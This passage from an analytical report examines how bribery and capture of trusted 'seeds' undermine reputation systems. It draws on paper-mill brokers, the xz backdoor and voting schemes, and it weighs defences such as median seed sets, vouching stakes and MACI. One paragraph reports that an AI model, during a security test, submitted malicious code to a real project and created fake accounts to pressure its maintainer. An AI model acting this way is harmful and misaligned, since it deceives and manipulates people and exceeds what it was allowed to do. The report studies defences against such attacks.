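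None of this shows that anyone paid the editors. Editors might accept bad papers for money, as a favour to friends, in exchange for having their own papers accepted, or out of carelessness. The data include no payments or prices, but they do show how much damage a few gatekeepers can allow when nobody compares their decisions.

An editor at PLOS ONE also has a much smaller share of the power than a seed usually does. Out of more than 250,000 articles, the average editor accepted about 15 in all, and the flagged editors about 80 each. In a network with ten seeds, each seed controls a tenth of the restarts.

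Friendship may influence editors more often than money does. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) reports an analysis which found that more than 10,000 papers from two publishers broke the journals' own rules on past collaborations between authors and the editors handling their papers. Many of these papers may be sound, since specialists in a small field have often worked together. But an editor inclined to help a former colleague doesn't need a bribe to do so, and a search for payments would not detect it.

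### When the whole journal is for sale

Some brokers sell access to entire journals. Richardson and colleagues tracked the Academic Research and Development Association, a business whose website listed journals in which it said it could guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Of the 188 journals that appeared on it over those years, the researchers describe 17 as suspected "hijacked" journals, meaning that a paper mill has gained complete editorial control of a once-legitimate title. A hijacked journal is comparable to a seed account that an attacker has captured, while an editor who accepts one bad paper for a broker is comparable to a seed member who sells a single endorsement.

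Databases of scientific literature such as Scopus punish bad journals by dropping them. This makes the journals much less attractive to authors whose employers count only indexed publications. Scopus later dropped a third (13 of 39) of the indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5 per cent of all the journals it covered, which suggests that Scopus was identifying many of the journals that should be dropped.

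ARDA stayed in business after the punishment. In May 2021 it removed from its website a group of journals that Scopus had dropped, and it later replaced them with others. The journals bore most of the loss, while the broker moved its customers elsewhere. Scopus and a rival database, Web of Science, each drop about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish papers suspected of coming from paper mills. A reputation network that expels corrupt seeds would face a similar problem if the buyer could keep finding new seeds to bribe, although it would have far fewer seeds to watch than Scopus has journals.

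### The xz case

Attackers can also gain a position of trust by working for it. Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a free compression program that a volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained almost alone for years. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. The following year, several accounts with little or no history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and publish new versions.

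In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it the next month while investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, which limited the damage.

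Collin's position was much like a seed's. Companies and volunteers who assemble versions of Linux accepted new releases because they came from the project's maintainer, and when Collin shared that role with Jia Tan, they trusted Jia Tan too. There is no sign that anyone paid Collin. The attacker spent more than two years on patient and mostly genuine work, which would have satisfied most checks on Jia Tan's past conduct.

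Security researchers widely suspect that the attacker also controlled the complaining accounts. If so, they were Sybil identities, which EigenTrust can give scores of zero but cannot stop from influencing the people whose endorsements count. Even with no score, the accounts could write to an overworked volunteer, who had no easy way of knowing that the complaints might all come from one person.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's AI model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test that July, and had created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off Anthropic's misuse filters for the test. According to its *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm.

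### The bribes missing from the record

A bribe normally becomes public only if the gatekeeper accepts it and somebody finds out and has enough evidence to publish. Refused offers usually stay unknown unless the gatekeeper reports them, and both sides of a successful bribe have strong reasons to keep quiet.

Unproven accusations can't fill the gap in documented cases. Caixin's *知名学者饶毅指顶级学术期刊主编索贿，出版社调查未发现证据* (2026) reports that a well-known scientist publicly accused the editor of a leading biomedical journal of soliciting and taking bribes. The publisher commissioned an outside investigation, which asked the scientist for proof, received nothing that substantiated the accusation, and found no evidence for it. The scientist repeated the accusation the next day and challenged the editor to resign or sue. A fair count of bribed editors has to exclude this case, although the same standard would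 also exclude a real bribe that was hidden well enough.

The number of proven cases is therefore a poor guide to how common bribery is. Suppose investigators prove that ten out of 1,000 gatekeepers took bribes. If they catch half of all bribe-takers, about 20 gatekeepers (2 per cent) took bribes, but if they catch only one in fifty, about 500 (50 per cent) did.

Research on paper mills suggests that a large share of misconduct can go undetected. According to Richardson and colleagues, experts agree that the vast majority of paper-mill products remain undetected. Even when suspicious articles are detected, journals often do not retract them. In a set of 2,213 articles that shared images with other papers in suspicious ways, journals had retracted only 34.1 per cent.

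The number of suspected paper-mill articles has been doubling every year and a half, while the total number of scientific publications has been doubling every 15 years. Fraud may be growing that fast, but Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that it may always have happened on a large scale and that people may have only recently begun to notice.

The lack of a known bribed seed is weak evidence that bribery is rare, for the same reason. Suppose fifty seeds each have a 6 per cent chance of being bribed in a given year. Even if every bribe came to light, about one year in twenty would pass with none discovered. If only one bribe in ten came to light, the same would be true with a 60 per cent chance per seed.

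The documented cases are also a biased sample of bribe prices. A completed bribe shows that the seller would take that amount or less, while a refusal means the gatekeeper wanted more or would not sell at all. Most refusals go unrecorded, so the known prices come mainly from people who were willing to sell. Arbitrum's prices are known in such detail because LobbyFi's customers traded openly, but those prices were for the votes of token holders with no reputation at stake. A named seed with a good income to protect would probably ask for much more than a twentieth of a cent per vote.

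## Designs meant to survive the bribery of seeds, and their tests

Bribing seeds pays when the attacker's gain, G, is larger than kq(V + S), where k is the number of seeds needed and q(V + S) is the price of each. A defence can raise k, q, V or S, or reduce what a bribed seed is worth to the attacker. It can also make the seeds hard to find, or keep the attacker from checking that bribed seeds did what they were paid to do.

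### Five seed sets and a median

MagMell, Prost's design for scientific publishing, has five seed sets with no members in common. It calculates each account's trust separately from each set and takes the median of the five results.

The network fills the seats in each seed set by lot, spreading the draw across research fields and types of institution. Most seats go to members with a high reputation and a solid record. A fifth go to members drawn from the whole membership, whatever their reputation, because otherwise the dominant groups might gradually fill the sets with people who share their preferences. The network replaces a fifth of each set every year.

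Suppose Ben is honest and Mal is a fake account that no honest member has endorsed. The table shows their trust, in arbitrary units, when an attacker controls some of the sets.

| Account | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, no set captured | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Ben, sets 1 and 2 captured | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mal, sets 1 and 2 captured | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
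| Mal, sets 1, 2 and 3 captured | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 54 |

With two sets captured, the attacker can lower Ben's median slightly but can't raise Mal's at all. Prost points out that an attacker who captures fewer than half of the sets can't push the median outside the range of the other sets' values.

### One bribe in each of three sets

This guarantee is about captured sets, but an attacker can change a set's result by buying only some of its seeds. Suppose each set has ten equal seeds, the restart probability is 0.15, and nobody else endorses the seeds that the attacker buys. By the damage formula, one bought seed gives the attacker's accounts 8.5 per cent of the trust in its set's calculation. If the attacker buys one seed in each of three sets and all three seeds endorse the same accounts, three of the five results are 8.5 per cent, and so is the median.

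MagMell uses short random walks instead of EigenTrust's restarts, and Prost doesn't fix the size of the sets, so the percentage could differ, but the number of bribes needed would still be three.

The next table compares this arrangement with a single set of all fifty seeds, assuming that the attacker spreads the bribes as effectively as possible.

| Seeds bribed | Attacker's trust, median of five sets of ten | Attacker's trust, one set of fifty |
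|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 6 | 17% | 10.2% |

The median makes the first two bribes worthless, which is a real obstacle for an attacker with little money or few contacts. But an attacker who can afford three bribes gains more than they would by spending the same money on a single set of all fifty seeds.

Something similar happens when seeds are dishonest by chance. If each seed has a 2 per cent chance of being for sale, a set of ten has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one such seed. With five sets, the chance that at least three contain one is only 5 per cent. If the chance per seed rises to 10 per cent, these figures become 65 and 77 per cent, so five sets are worse than one. The median helps only when each set is more likely than not to contain no seed that is for sale.

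An attacker may also need much less than 8.5 per cent. MagMell uses an account's seed trust mainly as a threshold, giving full marks to any account above the lowest 2 per cent of its research community. Three corrupt seeds could therefore divide their endorsements among many buyers and still get them all past the threshold.

Yearly replacement limits how long a bought seat stays useful. If the two longest-serving members of each set of ten leave every year, each member serves for five years, but two are always in their last year, when bribes are cheapest. This effect should be weaker for researchers, whose careers continue after they give up the seat. Choosing the departing members by lot would help, since no seed would know that its term was about to end.

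Even if no seed could be bribed, an attacker could still bribe the committee of institutions, such as libraries and universities, that MagMell depends on to keep its records. With ten institutions, four corrupt ones could block any entry they disliked, and seven could approve entries that break the rules, although other members' computers would detect this.

### What MagMell's simulations tested

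None of Prost's experiments included a bribed or captured seed, and the paper lists seed selection among the features it did not simulate. All the results come from artificial data.

The experiments tested more ordinary manipulation. MagMell measures each author in up to ten ways and uses the lowest result, so an attacker who inflates one measure gains nothing if another drops. In simulations, authors who added 20 or more fake recognitions, such as citations from accounts they controlled, fell by 17 to 62 places on a scale of 100. When Prost averaged the measures instead, 400 fake recognitions raised a newcomer by 42 places. However, using the lowest result ranked honest authors less accurately. The correlation between their rank and the quality of their work was 0.51, compared with 0.62 for the average.

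These results don't apply to an attacker who has bribed seeds. The simulated fake accounts had a seed trust of at most 0.2, while ordinary members had between 0.5 and 1.5. The attack failed because one of MagMell's measures is the trust of an author's endorsers, and the fake accounts had too little of it. Endorsements from bribed seeds could supply the missing trust.

Prost also simulated a ring of colluding authors with ordinary levels of trust. The ring failed because its members worked in the same field and returned one another's recognition, both of which were penalised. An attacker with bribed seeds could avoid both penalties by creating trusted accounts in other fields that give recognition without receiving any in return. The simulations did not include this attack. In a test that counted only recognition, 100 endorsements from the ring raised a newcomer by 37.5 places, which gives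 a rough idea of the possible gain.

### Keeping the seeds secret

MagMell publishes the names of its seeds, so a briber knows whom to approach. If seeds stayed anonymous, as EigenTrust's designers suggested, a briber would have to guess. In Grandi and Turrini's restaurant model, guessing whom to bribe earned nothing on average when everyone rated the restaurant.

It is hard to keep the identity of seeds secret. In the distributed procedure that Kamvar and colleagues published, each peer begins by asking everyone who has downloaded from it for their starting trust value. Only seeds give an answer above zero, so an attacker could send a peer one good file and learn from its first reply whether it is a seed. Giving every peer the same starting value would prevent this without changing the final scores.

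Public records can also expose the seeds, because only seeds receive restarts. Where scores and endorsements are both public, as they often are on a blockchain, anyone can subtract what endorsements contribute to a member's score and see whether anything is left:

t_i − (1 − a) Σ_j c_ji t_j = ap_i

In the four-member example, Ana's score is 0.327, and Ben's endorsement contributes 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.278 = 0.177 of it. The remaining 0.150 is the whole restart probability, so Ana must be the only seed. The same calculation leaves a remainder of zero for each of the other three members.

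Even if the network hides endorsements, an attacker can still look for seeds by checking scores repeatedly. With three seeds and a restart probability of 0.15, every seed has at least 5 per cent of all trust, while the average in a network of 105 members is below 1 per cent. In the simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, seeds had above-average scores, which narrows the search. The seeds were also always online and started with ten connections, while ordinary good peers were often offline and started with two.

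The secure version of EigenTrust adds a risk, because the peers that calculate a member's score, called score managers, need to know that member's starting trust. A hash function, which turns an identifier into an unpredictable number, determines who manages whom. Kamvar and colleagues argue that managers can't tell whose score they are calculating, because nobody can run the function backwards. But the identifier may be an internet address, so an attacker could identify the member by running every known address through the function and looking for a match. With three managers per member, an attacker who controls a tenth of all peers would control at least one manager for about 27 per cent of the seeds.

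Keeping the seeds' identities secret works better against theft and threats than against bribery, because a seed that wants to sell its endorsement can reveal itself to a buyer. It can prove that it is a seed by endorsing a test account and letting the buyer watch the account's score rise.

Keeping seeds secret also makes some bribes cheaper. If members don't know who the seeds are, they can't watch the seeds' endorsements with special care, so q falls. They also can't object to a bad choice of seed. Somebody has to choose the seeds, so at least one person has a list that an attacker could steal or buy.

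### Making endorsers pay for fraud

A vouching stake raises S, the amount a corrupt endorser stands to lose. In MagMell, a member who vouches for a newcomer locks up some of their own reputation for a year. If the network punishes the newcomer during that year for collusion or for being a Sybil identity, the member loses the stake. Each member can vouch for up to five newcomers a year, and newcomers can't vouch for anyone during their first six months.

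In Prost, the network destroys lost stakes rather than giving them to another member, so nobody profits directly from someone else's loss. Members also can't transfer reputation, so a briber could refund a lost deposit of money but could only offer money in place of lost reputation.

A seed can also lose its seat, along with any future income from it, if its trust flows mainly to groups of accounts that the network later identifies as colluding. This penalty adds to V but takes effect only after the damage has begun.

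These rules could also punish many honest seeds that were deceived. If 3 per cent of the newcomers that careful seeds vouch for turn out to be fraudulent, a seed that vouches for five newcomers a year has a 14 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. A network with fifty honest seeds that dismissed each seed after one mistake would lose about seven of them every year. Waiting for a second mistake within a year would reduce each honest seed's risk of dismissal to under 1 per cent, but a corrupt seed could then sell one endorsement a year without losing its position.

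An attacker can also use the penalty to get honest seeds dismissed. The attacker behaves well until a seed vouches for one of the attacker's accounts, then cheats openly.

Sponsors of unusual people would be the most likely to suffer from the network's mistakes. MagMell's simulated checks sent about 5 per cent of honest accounts to a human examiner. In a more varied population, they sent 9.5 per cent of honest members with unusual but legitimate habits, such as reading very fast, and 3.5 per cent of other honest members. Even if examiners cleared nine out of ten of these members, a sponsor would be nearly three times as likely to lose a stake over an unusual newcomer as over a conventional one. Sponsors who noticed this would prefer conventional newcomers.

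Stakes may also make honest members endorse less. Prost calculated how members would behave if they had to stake reputation on their judgements of papers. When they lost nothing by locking up the stake, members who didn't mind risk judged every paper they came across, and 75 per cent of their judgements were right. When they lost 5 per cent of the stake by locking it up, they judged only 31 per cent of papers but were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Strongly risk-averse members judged about 11 per cent. If people who endorse other members react in the same way, stakes would make endorsements more reliable but much rarer, which is a serious problem for a young network that has few to begin with.

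The deterrent also depends on somebody discovering the fraud. In a simulation where authors, readers and critics interacted for two years, 98 per cent of honest criticisms were still unsettled at the deadline. Settling a criticism depended on how independent readers later responded, and criticised papers averaged only 1.4 independent reads, against 79 for endorsed papers. Fake accounts that few people deal with might escape attention for the same reason, which would keep q low.

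Large groups can be hard to detect even when they are active. Prost simulated a coalition of 5 per cent of authors who always endorsed one another. Without checks, its members ranked 45 places above equally good honest authors. Checks that penalised only the most abnormal 2 per cent of authors reduced this advantage only to 34 places, because the coalition was large enough to make its behaviour look less unusual. With a fixed limit on how much recognition authors could return to one another, members ranked 27 places below the honest authors.

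This is encouraging evidence for fixed limits, but the simulations did not test vouching stakes. Prost has not yet decided how large the stakes should be.

### Votes that nobody can prove

Seeds or ordinary members sometimes vote on whom to admit, whom to expel or who should become a seed. A good secret ballot leaves a briber without proof of how anyone voted.

MACI, or Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure, is a blockchain voting system that Buterin proposed in 2019. Each voter registers a key, signs a vote with it and encrypts the vote so that only a coordinator can read it. Voters can also replace their key by sending an encrypted message, and the system then ignores votes signed with the old one.

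Suppose Ben takes a bribe and shows the buyer a signed vote. The buyer can't tell whether the vote will count, because Ben may already have replaced the key used to sign it. When voting ends, the coordinator publishes the result with a mathematical proof that it is correct, without revealing how anyone voted.

If only three in ten bribed voters keep their word, the briber pays more than three times the bribe for each vote gained. Secrecy also rules out schemes in which the briber must see each vote, such as the three-penny purchase of the green space in Dal Bó's example.

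The coordinator is the main weakness. It can't falsify the result, but it can read every vote and could sell what it knows. Secrecy is also harder to preserve in a small group. If ten seeds vote and the result is ten to nothing, everyone knows how each seed voted.

Dark DAOs pose another problem, because Ben can't secretly break the agreement if Ben's key has only ever existed inside a sealed processor that won't replace it. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that voters prove they have unrestricted use of their keys. In one version, a sealed processor certifies that it will give its owner the key. In another, the voter uses the key in a calculation that only a Bitcoin-mining chip could finish in time, and such a chip has no sealed area to hide the key in. Once Ben has had free access to the key, no buyer can be sure that Ben didn't keep a copy. Kelkar and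 colleagues proved both methods secure under their assumptions and built a working prototype.

clr.fund, which distributes money among Ethereum projects, has used MACI. This shows that people can run votes with MACI, but not how many bribes it has prevented.

Neither tool does much to protect endorsements. Even if a network encrypted all of them, a buyer could check their own score to confirm that the seed had endorsed them. With ten seeds and a restart probability of 0.15, a new account that receives all of one seed's endorsements goes from zero to about 1.3 per cent of all trust, enough for the buyer to notice easily. Hiding endorsements would also stop other members from seeing who had vouched for a fraud, so they couldn't enforce a vouching stake. A proof of key possession doesn't stop a seed from signing a purchased endorsement itself.

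### Burning money instead of naming seeds

Some designs avoid naming seeds altogether. Alexopoulos, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues (2019), in *TRIDEnT*, describe a marketplace where organisations sell one another warnings about cyberattacks. Newcomers get their initial trust by "burning" cryptocurrency, which means making it permanently impossible to spend. If r is the amount burned divided by a baseline fee, the initial trust is

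f = 1 − 1 / (1 + log₂(r + 1))

The formula makes high initial trust expensive:

| Amount burned | Initial trust |
|---|---|
| The baseline fee | 0.50 |
| 3 times the fee | 0.67 |
| 7 times the fee | 0.75 |
| 20 times the fee | 0.81 |
| 511 times the fee | 0.90 |

Customers' ratings gradually replace this initial trust. If users decide that ten ratings are enough to judge a seller, five ratings make up 83 per cent of the score. The score of a newcomer who burned 20 times the fee would drop from 0.81 to 0.14 after five bad ratings.

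This design has no seed to bribe, and cheats pay a fee in advance whether or not anyone catches them. The design works only if the fee is higher than the profit a cheat can make before the bad ratings arrive. Alexopoulos and colleagues let whoever runs the market set the baseline fee. A fee high enough to stop wealthy cheats may also keep out honest newcomers with little money, which is why Prost rejected entry fees for MagMell.

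An attacker may get a higher score by registering fake customers than by burning more money on one account. Suppose the attacker registers a seller and ten buyers at the baseline fee, and each buyer subscribes to the seller's warnings and gives them a good rating. The seller's score is then 1, because ten ratings completely replace the initial trust. This costs eleven fees plus transaction costs, since all payments for the warnings stay among the attacker's accounts. Burning eleven fees on the seller alone would give a score of only 0.78.

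Alexopoulos and colleagues argue that registration fees make attacks with many identities expensive, but their formula counts every rating equally, so an attack needs only ten buyers. Users can choose a different formula, such as one that gives more weight to ratings from established members, but they would then face the original problem of deciding whom to trust first.

Burning cryptocurrency in their prototype also costs newcomers less than it seems to. They can't get the cryptocurrency back, but they receive the market's own tokens, which they can spend on warnings. The attacker's ten buyers could pass their tokens to the seller.

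The researchers ran the prototype on a test version of Ethereum. Setting up a subscription would have cost less than one euro at September 2018 prices. They also proved that two rival companies would regularly buy warnings from each other if sharing was cheap enough. Neither result shows whether burning money keeps cheats out, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the system in real use.

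### Paying users for accurate endorsements

In *Trustworthy Reputation Games and Applications to Proof-of-Reputation Blockchains*, Drineas, Nema and colleagues (2025) propose asking all users whom they trust and rewarding them for being right. Their design is for blockchains that use reputation to select the servers that confirm transactions.

Each user divides one unit of endorsement among the servers, and a server's reputation is the average it receives. Every server that then follows the rules earns a fixed reward for its endorsers, who share it in proportion to their endorsements. User i can expect to earn

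Σ_j R_j e_ij / E_j

where R_j is the chance that server j behaves correctly, e_ij is the user's endorsement of that server and E_j is the total from all users.

Suppose 100 users each have one unit of endorsement to divide between two servers, A with a 90 per cent chance of behaving correctly and B with a 60 per cent chance. If a server behaves correctly, its endorsers share a reward of $1,000. If everyone splits their unit equally, a unit on A is worth $900/50 = $18 on average and a unit on B only $12, so users have a reason to move towards A. They stop when A has 60 units and B has 40, because a unit on either is then worth $15. This ratio matches that of the two chances, so anyone can read the servers' relative reliability from the endorsements.

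Drineas and colleagues proved that this is the only equilibrium if everyone knows the true chances. If all users share the same slightly inaccurate estimates, honest reporting is still close to the best choice, and the inaccuracy matters less as the number of users grows.

The proofs cover only rewards inside the game, and a small outside bribe can outweigh them. In the example, a user who puts the whole unit on B while everyone else reports honestly can expect to earn $14.78 instead of $15, so a bribe of 23 cents is enough. Seventeen such users would put B ahead of A. If they all knew about the plan, each could earn $5.76 more by endorsing only A, so the attacker would have to pay about $98 in total to reverse the ranking.

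The game also needs a reliable list of users, because an attacker with seventeen fake users wouldn't have to bribe anybody. It assumes that the set of servers is fixed and that everyone can see whether a server followed the rules. It sets only initial reputations, so a server could behave well at first and cheat after it is selected. The blockchain design that Drineas and colleagues build on has a backup system for this case. The backup is based on staked money and takes over temporarily if the selected servers cause a failure.

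The game therefore replaces trust in a few seeds with trust that most listed users are real, well informed and unbribed. The paper supports the game with proofs but reports no experiments with people.

The table compares all the defences by the failure they address and the evidence that they work against bribery.

| Defence | Failure addressed | Main gap | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
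| Several seed sets with a median | One or two corrupt seeds | One bribe in each of three sets is enough | Weak: a proof about whole sets, no test with bribed seeds |
| Drawing lots and rotation | Lasting capture of seats | Departing seeds have less to lose | Very weak: untested |
| Secret seeds | Attackers who must find their target | Scores can expose seeds, and willing sellers can come forward | Weak: one finding about scores in simulations |
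| Vouching stakes and removal | Bribed or careless endorsements | Deceived endorsers also pay, and fraud may go unnoticed | Weak: only related rules simulated |
| Secret ballots such as MACI | Bribed votes | The coordinator can read votes, and endorsements remain exposed | Moderate for votes: cryptographic proofs and real use |
| Proofs of key possession | Rented keys | A seed can still sign for a buyer | Moderate for votes: proofs and a prototype |
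| Burning money | Dependence on named seeds | An attacker can create customers, and poor newcomers may stay out | Weak: a prototype without real users |
| Rewards for accurate endorsements | Dependence on named seeds | Small bribes and fake users can change the ranking | Weak: proofs that leave out bribes |
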